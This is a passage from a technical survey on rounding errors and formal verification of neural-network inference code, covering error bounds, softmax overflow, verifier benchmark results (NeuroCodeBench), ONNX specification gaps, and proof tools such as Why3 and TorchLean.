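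They calculated the weight-dependent part of c for GPT-2 XL and found it so large that they call the worst-case bound "practically vacuous". They also measured the real error by running the model on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens and comparing the results with those of a 64-bit version. The error in the trained model did grow exponentially, but slowly.

*LAMP* (2026) concludes from this kind of result that the total error of a deep network is hard to control, but the error added by each step is much easier to control. An engine's developers can realistically prove a tight limit on the error of each dot product, normalisation and softmax. For the complete network, they mostly have to rely on measurements, which cover only the inputs they tried. This gap also affects robustness proofs, since most of them assume exact arithmetic.

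### Backward error

Beuzeville and colleagues avoid the growth with depth by measuring the backward error rather than the error in the output. The backward error is the relative change in the weights needed to get a slightly different network whose exact output is the one the program computed.

For a dot product, the earlier derivation already gives the answer. Each product w_i · x_i comes with error factors, and multiplying w_i by those factors gives the altered weight. No weight changes by more than a fraction g. An activation function adds an error of its own, which the analysis also turns into a change in the weights. The limit for a layer with n inputs is then

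(n + ℓ/κ)u / (1 − (n + ℓ/κ)u),

where ℓu is the largest relative error of the activation function and κ is its condition number, the relative change in its output divided by a small relative change in its input.

This limit on the backward error depends on the size of each layer but not on the number of layers. The difference between the computed and exact outputs can still grow with depth, because it is roughly at most the backward error times the condition number of the whole network, which can be huge. The analysis separates these two causes of a bad result. If the backward error is small and the output is still far off, the network is sensitive to tiny changes in its weights, and more careful code in the same number format will not help much.

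The term ℓ/κ is a problem where an activation function is nearly flat. For example, the binary32 value of tanh(10) is exactly 1. The exact tanh never reaches 1, so no change in the weights can account for this result, even though the error is only 0.000000004. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* notes the same limitation of the method and measures the output error directly instead.

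Beuzeville and colleagues tested their bounds on two small networks trained to recognise clothing in images, with the matrix-vector products written as plain loops in C. The worst-case bounds were far above the measured errors. The √n bound followed the trend of the errors but still overestimated them, and the version for weights that average zero came much closer. They computed the last two bounds with λ = 1, which makes the formula for the probability negative, so these bounds are good estimates but not guarantees. The network with convolutional layers had about a tenth of the other's backward error but a similar output error, so it was about ten times as sensitive.

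### Softmax

In softmax, the main danger is overflow. The largest binary32 number is just under 2^128, so `expf` returns infinity for inputs above about 128 × ln 2, or 88.7. As the example with scores of 100 and 99 showed, infinity divided by infinity then gives NaN. Softmax without the subtraction can also fail in two less obvious ways:

- If two scores are both 88.5, each exponential is about 2.7 × 10^38, which fits, but their sum overflows. Dividing by infinity gives weights of 0 and 0 instead of 0.5 and 0.5.
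- If both scores are −200, both exponentials underflow to 0, and 0/0 is NaN.

Subtracting the largest score prevents all of these failures. Every difference is zero or negative, so no exponential exceeds 1. The largest score gives exp(0) = 1, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of scores, and the division is safe. This requires only that every score be finite. If one is infinite, the subtraction computes infinity minus infinity, which is NaN.

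The subtraction has a small cost in accuracy. Budzinskiy and colleagues quote an earlier result that the relative error of each weight is at most about

(n + 2 + 2 · (largest score − smallest score)) · u.

The error bound depends on the range of the scores because the exponential turns an absolute error in its input into a relative error in its output. If a score is 80 below the maximum, rounding the difference can change it by up to 80u, where u is the unit roundoff, which changes the exponential by a relative amount of about 80u. For 256 scores that span a range of 100, the bound is about 0.003%.

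With a million scores, the limit would be about 6%. But in trained models, a few scores usually dominate, and most of the exponentials are too small to change the running total. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that if the largest score comes first and only about 100 of the million matter, the error is at most about 140u, or 0.0008%.

Small relative errors in the scores can cause large errors in the weights, even if the softmax itself is computed accurately. For example, if two scores should both be 1,000 but errors of 0.1% make them 1,001 and 999, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.5 each.

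### Computer-checked proofs for C code

All these derivations are about formulas, and a C program may not compute the formula that someone analysed. Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, divide the problem into four levels, all inside the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq:

1. The C program.
2. A floating-point model, which is a short mathematical function that performs the same rounded operations.
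3. A real-number model, which is the same function in exact arithmetic.
4. The mathematical problem that the program should solve.

A separate proof connects each level to the next. A proof in the Verified Software Toolchain, a system for proving C programs correct inside Rocq, shows that the program computes exactly what the floating-point model does. VCFloat2, a tool for analyzing rounding errors, then bounds the difference between the floating-point and real-number models. Appel and Bindel's *Formally Verified Numerical Methods* describes how Rocq joins these results into one theorem. If the program's result is within p of the real-number model's result, and that result is within q of the true solution, then the program's result is within p + q of the true solution.

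The last step matters for programs that approximate something, such as the path of a moving object. An inference engine usually doesn't need it, because the real-number model is the network itself. The first two proofs establish conformity and accuracy, two of the meanings of "correct" set out at the start.

VCFloat2 does much of the rounding analysis automatically. Appel and Kellison's example comes from a simulation of an oscillating weight:

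x + h · (v + (h/2) · (3 − x)), where h = 1/32, x is between 2 and 4, and v is between −2 and 2.

The tool inserts a δ and an ε for each operation and then removes those it can prove to be zero. For example, multiplying by 1/32 is exact because it only changes the exponent, and 3 − x is exact because the two numbers are close together. Apart from negligible terms, the remaining error is at most 4u + 2u/32 + 2u/32, or about 0.000000246. This proves the target of one in four million (0.00000025) by a narrow margin.

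This approach suits short formulas. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) reports that tools for automatically analyzing rounding errors mostly handle code without loops or branches and struggle beyond a few hundred operations. A single row of 288 weights requires 576 operations.

LAProof handles loops by using induction to prove theorems for vectors of every length. It covers sums, dot products, matrix-vector products, and matrix-matrix products. For the matrix-vector product, it proves that the computed result equals (M + ΔM)x + η, where ΔM changes each weight by at most a fraction (1 + u)^n − 1 and η is the tiny contribution from underflow. The theorems hold for any standard IEEE format and depend only on a formal model of IEEE arithmetic.

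They also require that nothing overflows, and LAProof gives a condition that guarantees this. For rows of 4,096 binary32 numbers, it is enough that no weight or input exceeds about 2.9 × 10^17. A loader could check the weights once. Normalisation limits each element of a 4,096-element vector to about 64 times the largest normalisation weight, so the condition would be easy to prove for the matrix products that directly follow normalisation.

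Kellison and colleagues then connected the theorems to a real C function that multiplies a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector. The function stores only the non-zero elements, along with their column numbers and the position where each row starts. For example, the row 10, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0 becomes the values 10 and −2 with column numbers 0 and 4. They used the Verified Software Toolchain to prove that if the arrays are valid and all the numbers are finite, the function stores the same product as the floating-point model and leaves all other memory unchanged.

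The model multiplies every element, including the zeros, while the C function skips them. This makes no difference in real arithmetic, but in floating point, 0 times infinity is NaN, and adding a zero can turn −0 into +0. The proof therefore requires finite inputs and treats the two zeros as equal. It also treats any two non-finite results as equivalent, because a running total might still overflow. *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion* (2025) covers code that converts matrices into this compressed format.

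The function uses 64-bit numbers and an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. The loop in llama2.c is simpler because it has no column numbers to look up, and LAProof's dot-product theorem already covers its arithmetic. A proof for that loop would mainly need to link the C code to the model. Softmax would also require assuming the accuracy of C's maths functions, which the toolchain does not prove.

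Few such theorems are available. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and found that only 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern numerical error or the convergence of numerical methods. Their Lean library, VSCL, includes material from all 28 chapters of a standard textbook on rounding errors. Their remaining work includes underflow and special values such as NaN.

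### Larger programs

*Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis* (Lohar, 2023) combines two analyses to handle programs too large for these methods. The first uses abstract interpretation or fuzzing on the whole program to find the range of values that reaches each numerical kernel, a short piece of code that does the main arithmetic. The second uses a sound tool to check each kernel for NaN, infinity and large rounding errors within those ranges. Lohar applied this approach to C and C++ programs of more than 2,000 lines, which is longer than llama2.c.

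The strength of the result depends on where the ranges came from. Abstract interpretation gives ranges that cover every run, but they may be too wide to prove anything useful. Fuzzing gives narrower ranges based only on the runs it tried. If the scores reaching softmax stayed between −50 and 50 during fuzzing, the analysis could prove that the error is small for that range, but a new prompt might produce a score of 60, which the proof would not cover. An engine could check the range at run time and report any value outside it.

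Lohar also solves the reverse problem for small networks that control machines. Given the largest error the user will accept, the method chooses how many bits to use for each fixed-point number and guarantees that the network stays within that error. It handles networks with thousands of parameters, whereas stories15M has about 15 million.

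## How reliable are automatic verifiers on neural-network code?

Automatic software verifiers are much easier to use than the proof assistants needed for the rounding proofs described above. The user writes a C program that contains a property, and the verifier reports "safe" if the property always holds or "unsafe" if some input violates it. To test such tools on neural-network code, Manino and colleagues wrote NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers, and ran eight verifiers on it. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, the wrong one for 3% and no verdict for the other 86%.

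### 912 programs with known answers

Each program contains one property. The program below checks that ReLU returns 0 for every input that isn't positive:

```c
float relu(float x) {
    return fmaxf(x, 0.0f);
}
int main() {
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();      /* any float */
    __VERIFIER_assume(islessequal(x, 0.0f));  /* precondition */
    float y = relu(x);
    if (y != 0.0) reach_error();              /* y must be 0 */
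    return 0;
}
```

The first `__VERIFIER` function can return any `float` value. The second discards every run in which `x` is positive or NaN. If any remaining run reaches `reach_error`, the program is unsafe. About 2.1 billion floats satisfy the precondition and none of them leads to the error call, so the correct verdict is "safe".

The set has 450 safe programs and 462 unsafe ones, so a tool that always gave the same verdict would be wrong about half the time. The nine categories range from single maths functions and activation functions, through single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. The code generators onnx2c and keras2c produced the C code for the networks. Two categories reuse networks from a competition for network verifiers, which prove properties of the mathematical network. One contains controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole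 on a cart or docking a lunar lander. The other contains networks that estimate how likely a moving system, such as an F-16 aircraft, is to follow a given path.

Manino and colleagues needed to know the correct verdict for each program without relying on the tools under test. For 211 programs, they ran the code on every float in the relevant range. They designed another 370 so that the correct verdict follows from the construction. For example, one category uses networks whose outputs for any two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs. If each of the k values in an input stays within 0.1 of its central value, the output can't rise more than 0.1 × √k above its value at the center, so a program that checks this limit is safe.

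Another category turns logical formulas into networks. The construction of a formula that no input satisfies starts with "x and not x" and repeatedly replaces a clause c with two clauses, "c or y" and "c or not y". Together, these mean the same as c, so the formula grows but remains impossible to satisfy. The matching network can therefore never produce the forbidden output, however large it is.

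The labels for the 331 programs in the two borrowed categories come from the competition's results. An "unsafe" label was kept only if the known counterexample also violated the property when rerun on the C code. No such check was available for the 125 programs labelled safe, so those labels depend on network verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

A few other labels are also less certain than those checked by exhaustive tests. One category contains Hopfield networks, which restore a pattern of plus and minus signs after some of the signs have changed. Manino and colleagues tested only the most and least favourable inputs to find the range of possible outputs. That is enough if the activation function never decreases, but SoftSign, which half of these networks use, can decrease in binary32. They also corrected one label in this category because an output that should have reached 1 stopped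 just short of it for some inputs.

### The scores

Manino and colleagues ran the versions of the tools that competed in the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, with the settings the tools' developers had chosen for the competition. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, four processor cores and 15 GB of memory. Someone who knew a tool's internals might get better results from it.

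| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

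CBMC, the bounded model checker, solved by far the most programs, 371, but a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms. All 66 of its "safe" verdicts were correct. A user can easily catch most of the false alarms by compiling the program and running it on the counterexample that CBMC supplies with each "unsafe" verdict. When Manino and colleagues replayed counterexamples of this kind for networks made only of simple ReLU layers, the outputs did not violate the property. Pinaka's 82 false alarms are harder to catch because it supplies no counterexamples.

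PeSCo's ten errors are fewer but more serious. Ten of its 34 "safe" verdicts were for unsafe programs, so it is not sound on this code. All ten programs were networks built from logical formulas, and PeSCo solved none of the programs in that category correctly.

A single run of a program cannot expose a wrong "safe" verdict. For some kinds of program, the verification competition SV-COMP requires a correctness witness, a file that records part of the argument so that another tool can check it. But *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists no supported witness format for the floating-point category, so the competition accepts a "safe" verdict there without evidence if it matches the known answer. Outside a competition there is no known answer, and the user has to trust the whole verifier instead of a small proof checker.

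ESBMC, another bounded model checker, solved 162 programs, the most of any tool that gave no wrong verdicts. The study's five authors all help develop ESBMC, but they say they treated it as an outside tool and did not change it for these experiments.

The tools gave nearly all their wrong verdicts within the first few seconds, whereas correct ones came throughout the 900 seconds. Nearly a third of the runs without a verdict also ended in the first few seconds, often because the tool didn't support a function in the code. More computing time would not help in those cases.

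### From single layers to whole networks

The average share of correct verdicts falls steeply as the programs get larger:

| Category | Programs | Average correct | Average wrong | Solved by CBMC | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 | 27 |
| Maths functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 | 25 |
| Networks with limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
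| Networks built from logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 | 16 |
| Networks that imitate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 | 0 |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability-density networks | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the controllers, and no tool solved a probability-density network. These networks are tiny, with 64 to 512 neurons.

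ESBMC's results show where proofs become infeasible. In the category with limited slope, the smallest networks have hidden layers of width 4 and between 69 and 77 weights, and ESBMC solved 10 of the 18 programs for these networks. The larger networks have hidden layers of width 8 or more and at least 233 weights. For these, ESBMC found a few violations but proved no program safe. It handled somewhat larger networks in the category built from logical formulas, where it solved all 12 programs with five variables and up to 322 weights. Those weights are small whole numbers such as −1, 0 and 1, which probably makes the multiplications much easier to analyse.

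The main obstacle is the arithmetic. Unlike memory safety, the property here concerns the network's output, so nearly every floating-point operation matters. A controller with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two outputs performs 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,480 multiplications. Each requires 576 one-bit products, for a total of about 2.6 million, not counting additions and rounding. The tool can simplify some of this because the weights are constants. But the four inputs total 128 bits, and to prove the program safe, the solver has to rule out a violation for every combination that satisfies the precondition.

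Doubling the width of the hidden layers roughly quadruples the number of multiplications. ESBMC's memory use dropped sharply for networks in the logical-formula category with more than about 6,000 weights. Manino and colleagues think this happened because the tool ran out of time while translating the program, before the solver started its more memory-intensive work. They also cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove two methods of matrix multiplication equivalent beyond a size of 10 × 10 × 10.

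Finding a violation is easier than proving that none exists, because a single violating input is enough. When Manino and colleagues studied networks that imitate a polynomial, unsafe programs were easier for the verifiers than safe ones, wherever the error limit lay. The researchers had expected the hardest programs to be those whose limit was closest to the true maximum error.

Verifiers do much better on programs where numerical calculations matter less. SV-COMP (2026) includes the Juliet memory-safety set of 3,271 test programs, on which CPAchecker scored the maximum 4,709 points. The same family of tools can therefore help check an engine's array accesses even when it is nearly useless for checking the engine's outputs.

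### Missing definitions of maths functions

The tools made the highest proportion of mistakes on maths functions and activation functions, even though these are much smaller than whole networks. CBMC gave 33 false alarms in each of these two categories, more than the number of correct verdicts it gave.

The cause is that the code of functions such as `expf` and `tanhf` is in the C library and not in the program. The header file `math.h` gives only their names and types. In NeuroCodeBench, 180 of the 912 programs call such a function. Each verifier has its own way of filling the gap:

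- CBMC lets most of these functions return any float, sometimes within a sensible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine.
- 2LS compares the name with a list of unsupported functions and gives up.
- CPAChecker and PeSCo usually stop with an error message.
- UAutomizer replaces the function with an approximation that allows too many results, and may then report that it can't reach a verdict.
- ESBMC has definitions of some of the functions built in, taken from the C library MUSL.

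CBMC's approach can easily cause a false alarm. A program in the benchmark's repository, emanino's *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, checks that `tanhf` never returns more than 1. This property is true, but a tool that assumes `tanhf` may return any float can use 5 as the return value and report a violation.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing C code to each program. Manino and colleagues tried this with the functions from MUSL and then with those from CORE-MATH. They had to leave out CORE-MATH's sine and cosine, which use 128-bit numbers that most verifiers don't support. Each cell below gives the number of correct verdicts and then the number of wrong ones, for all 912 programs:

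| Verifier | No definitions added | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2LS | 14 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

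CBMC and Pinaka improved the most with MUSL. Their combined false alarms fell from 203 to 30, and they solved almost as many programs as before. This suggests that missing definitions caused most of their mistakes. Missing definitions do not explain every mistake, since CBMC also gave 24 false alarms on the networks built from logical formulas, which use only ReLU.

The other tools gained little or got worse. ESBMC solved fewer programs, probably because it had more code to analyse. It also raised three alarms that Manino and colleagues confirmed were false by replaying the counterexamples. CPAChecker and PeSCo reached more verdicts, but most of their verdicts on programs with maths functions were wrong. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned no verdicts, even for programs that never call the added functions. Judging by its logs, UAutomizer probably failed on unsupported operations in the added code.

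With the MUSL definitions, wrong verdicts across all eight tools fell from 225 to 95, but correct verdicts also fell, from 793 to 716. Supplying the definitions is probably worthwhile with CBMC but not with UAutomizer.

The change also affects what the verdict means. Manino and colleagues set the correct answers on the assumption that every maths function is correctly rounded. MUSL doesn't guarantee that for most functions, so a property that holds for the ideal exponential could fail for MUSL's version. A tool that correctly reported this failure would be marked wrong. For real code, it makes sense to verify the program with the same library it will run with.

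### How the tools changed between 2018 and 2026

In the first version of *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) ran six leading verifiers on 607 properties, and all six gave many wrong verdicts relative to correct ones. The programs then became part of SV-COMP 2024. Developers could examine them and repair their tools before the competition, and most of the wrong verdicts disappeared. Several developers told Manino and colleagues informally that they had made the repairs because of the benchmark.

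Manino and colleagues also ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the newer set of 912 programs. The 2018 version gave 110 correct verdicts and 83 wrong ones. The 2023 version gave the most correct verdicts, 436, but also 295 wrong ones. It called 555 programs safe, and 210 of those were unsafe. The researchers traced the sudden rise in "safe" verdicts to a mistake in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction. This method tries to prove that if a property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step, so that one proof can cover a loop of any length. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the first NeuroCodeBench exposed it.

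The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts, but the number of correct ones fell to 162. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts but declared ten unsafe programs safe. The 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and ran out of time on the other 798 programs. The absence of errors in one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and anyone who relies on such a tool should rerun a set of programs with known answers after each update.

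The newer set entered SV-COMP in 2026. Some tools improved, but the effect was smaller than in 2024. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) puts the neural-network programs in a category called Floats, together with seven other collections of floating-point code, so the official scores describe neural networks only in part. A tool gets 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for declaring an unsafe program safe. Of a possible 2,371 points, SV-COMP reports these results:

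- ESBMC, in its k-induction configuration: 1,009, the highest score
- CPAchecker: 824
- UAutomizer: 757
- 2LS: 637
- PeSCo: 547
- DIVINE: 280
- Pinaka: −351
- CBMC: −785.

Beyer and Strejček list five of these tools, including CBMC and Pinaka, as 2026 entries with no active team, so nobody was adjusting them to the new programs.

The penalties largely determine this order. Under the same rules, ESBMC's 2024 results on the 912 programs would score 238 out of a possible 1,362 points, while CBMC's would score −1,499, even though CBMC solved more than twice as many programs. That ranking is useful to someone who must act on each verdict without checking it. A developer who is looking for bugs and can replay every counterexample may reasonably prefer CBMC.

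Manino and colleagues want verifiers to support the maths library directly and to use solving methods designed for neural networks. They plan to adapt two techniques from network verifiers to floating-point code. Branch and bound splits the set of inputs into smaller parts until the tool can reach a verdict on each one. The other technique encloses each activation function between straight lines, which makes the network's output much easier to bound. Network verifiers that use these techniques have handled networks with more than a million neurons, but in exact rather than floating-point arithmetic.

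## Can inference code be derived from a formal specification?

Automatic verifiers start from finished C code and often reach no verdict. Developers can instead define exactly what each operator computes and derive the C code from that definition, with a proof that the two agree. The usual description of a network doesn't include such an exact definition.

### What ONNX leaves open

Several tools that generate C code read networks from ONNX files. The ONNX standard defines its matrix multiplication operator, *MatMul*, only as a matrix product that "behaves like numpy.matmul", a function from a Python library. The definition therefore depends on another program, which may add the products in different orders on different processors.

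The entry for a more general product, ONNX's *Gemm*, gives a formula, which in its simplest form is

Y = α · A · B + β · C.

Suppose A and B each contain a single number, 2^127 and 2, while α is 0.5 and there is no C. The exact answer is 2^127, which fits in binary32. A program that scales A first computes 2^126 · 2 and gets the right answer. A program that multiplies A by B first gets 2^128, which overflows to infinity and stays infinite when halved. Both programs follow the formula. The entry does settle one such case by requiring that C not contribute when β is zero, so an infinity in C can't turn the result into NaN.

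The general ONNX specification deliberately leaves these choices open. An interpreter, a code generator or hardware may run the model, and a runtime may replace an operator's supplied definition with its own optimised kernel. The specification refers to IEEE 754 for the number formats but has no rule for rounding or the order of additions. This freedom helps ONNX work on many kinds of machine, but it means two conforming programs can return different numbers.

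A working group named SONNX ("Safe ONNX") is writing a stricter profile of the ONNX standard for safety-critical systems. The French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry leads the group with Airbus, according to the institute's *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Thales, ONERA, CEA and the University of Minho among the other members. The profile adds definitions and restrictions to ONNX. Jenn's *SONNX* describes the aim as meeting industrial and safety needs without diverging from the standard.

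### What aviation certification asks for

Aircraft makers need this precision because they have to show that the program on board still behaves like the network they tested. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing guidance, ED-324. In September 2025 it was still an unpublished draft, and it covered only systems whose failure would have less serious consequences.

The draft divides development into two phases. In the first, engineers train a network and check it against its requirements. In the second, they rebuild it for the aircraft's computer. A written description of the network connects the two phases. It must unambiguously define every operator and how operators combine. The final program must preserve the description's semantics. If it does, the engineers don't have to repeat the checks from the first phase.

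The guidance leaves "preserve" open to interpretation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition based on the measurements the network originally had to pass. For each measurement, the paper works out how far the program's outputs may differ from the trained network's before the result could cross its limit.

One of their examples is a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. Its average absolute error on the test data was 0.053, and the designer allowed up to 0.07. If every output of the final program is within 0.017 of the trained network's output, no error grows by more than 0.017, so the average can't exceed 0.07. The strictest of the eight measurements left a margin of 0.008.

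The generated C code, running on an embedded PowerPC processor, differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of that margin. A binary16 version also passed, with a largest difference of 0.003, but a bfloat16 version failed, with a largest difference of 0.02. Binary32 rounding therefore poses little risk for a small network like this one.

But Valot and colleagues measured these differences on 4,288 test samples, so another input could produce a larger one. They leave a sound proof of the margin to future work. A rounding error bound like the one derived earlier would provide that proof if it were below 0.008 for the whole network.

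They also distinguish four levels of detail at which a description can define a network:

| Level | What the description defines | In the matrix-vector loop |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | A function on real numbers | Each output is the sum of w · x over the row |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens outside their range | Values are binary32, and overflow gives infinity |
| SL2 | The order of all operations, and the approximations for functions such as exp | Start at zero and add from left to right |
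| SL3 | Registers, processor instructions and the rounding mode | Whether multiplying and adding rounds once or twice |

Matching the trained network bit for bit requires SL3. Valot and colleagues place ONNX at roughly SL0, because some operator definitions lack critical details. ONNX specifies the number formats but not what happens on overflow, so it does not reach SL1.

Their experiments also show how much manual work can be needed before any proof. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the type of recurrent layer in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool that generates C. They always had to alter the exported ONNX file before a generator would accept it. A mistake in such an edit changes the specification, so a proof that starts from the edited file can't detect it.

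### From a definition to C code with Why3

Members of SONNX have begun to derive C code from formal definitions of ONNX operators. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 SAIV symposium, comes with files for some operators, including addition, sigmoid, convolution and matrix multiplication. The work uses Why3, a deductive verification platform with its own language for specifications and programs.

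Each operator begins as a document for human readers, with a description in words, a formula and examples. The document also lists the restrictions on the operator's inputs, according to both ONNX and the SONNX profile. The formula then becomes an abstract definition in Why3. At this level, a tensor is a mathematical object with a shape and a value for each index, and memory plays no part. For the matrix-vector product, a simplified definition could be

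y(i) = S(i, n), where S(i, 0) = 0 and S(i, j + 1) = S(i, j) + w(i, j) · x(j).

Here S(i, j) is the sum of the first j products in row i.

The next step is a concrete program, also in Why3, that uses a structure called `ctensor` to represent a tensor as C would store it. A separate module handles the row-by-row layout of the array. For the matrix-vector product, the program would be essentially the double loop from llama2.c.

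Why3 must then prove that the concrete program refines the abstract definition, meaning it always returns the values the definition requires. The loop's main invariant is val = S(i, j). Both sides are 0 before the first iteration, and each iteration adds the same product to both. When the loop ends, j equals n, so val equals y(i). If the loop left out the last column, val would equal S(i, n − 1) and the proof would fail. The memory-safety contract for `matmul` could not detect this mistake.

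This argument doesn't use any law of arithmetic, because the program and the definition perform the same operations in the same order. It therefore works for both real numbers and binary32. If the definition were a sum with no stated order, the proof would have to rearrange terms, which is valid for real numbers but not for floats.

The project's documentation describes the abstract level as mathematical. The shared library defines a float datatype, but the documentation doesn't explain how that type rounds, and the meaning of the theorem depends on this. If the type follows the laws of real numbers, the proof ignores the C program's rounding errors. If it follows IEEE 754, the proof can determine the exact bits for addition and multiplication. The sigmoid result also depends on the C library's `expf`.

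Finally, Why3 extracts C code from the concrete program, using tables called drivers that map Why3's operations to pieces of C. The project compiles this code with gcc, but only to check its syntax. Several things remain to trust:

- that the abstract definition matches the document for human readers
- that Why3 generates the right proof obligations, and that solvers such as Alt-Ergo, Z3 and cvc5 are right when they accept them
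- that the extraction and its drivers preserve the program's meaning
- the C compiler and the maths library.

Verifying the generated C code again can reduce reliance on the extraction step. Sá and colleagues did this with Frama-C for code generated from Why3.

Critical Software describes two extensions. The SAIV paper also shows how to prove properties of a network, such as robustness, and its files include a specification of a logistic regression, about the smallest possible network. A companion paper covers the ONNX graph that connects the operators. The graph's abstract definition is non-deterministic, so it can allow several orders of execution, and the paper proves that the deterministic concrete program follows this definition.

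### One definition in Lean

Why3 connects a definition to C code, but engineers usually train the network in a separate framework and export it. An error in the export would leave them with verified code for the wrong network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this by keeping everything in the proof assistant Lean. A user writes the network once, in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph. The same graph is used to run the network, train it and prove theorems about it.

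The shape of each tensor is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes before the program runs. The network's definition doesn't fix the number type, so a user can interpret the same network over real numbers, intervals or binary32. The binary32 version, IEEE32Exec, is a bit-level model that includes infinities, NaN, both zeros and subnormal numbers. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations return the exact result rounded to binary32, as long as nothing overflows and no NaN appears. IEEE32Exec therefore defines the network's basic arithmetic precisely, which ONNX does not.

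TorchLean also checks certificates from outside tools. For example, a fast solver might calculate lower and upper bounds for every neuron to show that a network is robust. A checker in Lean repeats the steps and accepts the bounds only if they follow from the graph, so a bug in the solver should lead to a rejected certificate rather than a false claim. In one test, a small classifier identified 349 of 360 handwritten digits correctly, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust to small pixel changes.

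Such a check is not always a full Lean proof. On a harder set of 30 robustness problems, TorchLean's own methods certified at most six. The checker used the processor's ordinary floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic Lean's kernel can't check, so those results also depend on the hardware and Lean's compiled code being correct.

The exact binary32 model is extremely slow. One stage of training a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can call GPU code for faster runs, but nobody has proved that this code matches the definitions. George and colleagues state that they assume it does. The slow model could still be useful to a C programmer as a reference for tests on small inputs, because in basic arithmetic even a one-bit difference would mean that the two programs perform different operations.

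### GPU kernels proved against PyTorch

In October 2026, Browne and colleagues used TorchLean's definitions as the specification for GPU kernels written by language models. The kernels are in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for its GPUs, so the proofs do not cover C programs. They chose 30 tasks from KernelBench, including activation functions, matrix products and softmax.

For each task, one fixed program translates the PyTorch code into Lean, and another translates the CUDA kernel. An automatic solver, or a language model if the solver fails, then tries to prove that the two translations always return the same binary32 values. The kernel's translation replaces its parallel threads with one sequential program. This is valid only if the threads don't interfere with one another, which a separate tool, VerCors, has to prove.

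The equivalence proof covers a sequential program, so a second proof is needed to show that the GPU kernel behaves like that program. With up to five attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with an equivalence proof for all 30 tasks, but it obtained both proofs for the same kernel on only 22. GPT-5.6 Terra obtained equivalence proofs for 18 tasks and both proofs for the same kernel on 11.

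Lean has no model of the exact bits that a GPU's `expf` returns, so Browne and colleagues represent the exponential as an unknown function and assume nothing about it in the proof. This is enough for sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), because the kernel and the specification apply the function to the same number and then perform the same operations, so the proof holds whatever the function returns.

The method would not be able to prove that the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(-x)) equals exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)), although the two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. It is right to reject this proof because the formulas can differ in floating point. For x = 100 in binary32, the first gives 1, while the second overflows and gives NaN. The method also detected a kernel that used `__expf`, a faster and less accurate exponential. It treats `__expf` and `expf` as different unknown functions, so the proof failed and the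 model switched back to `expf`.

The theorem applies to a real run only if the PyTorch reference and the kernel compute the same exponential for every input. They do if both run on the same device and call the same library routine, but a CPU and a GPU may use different routines. For functions of one `float`, testing every possible input can show whether two routines agree.

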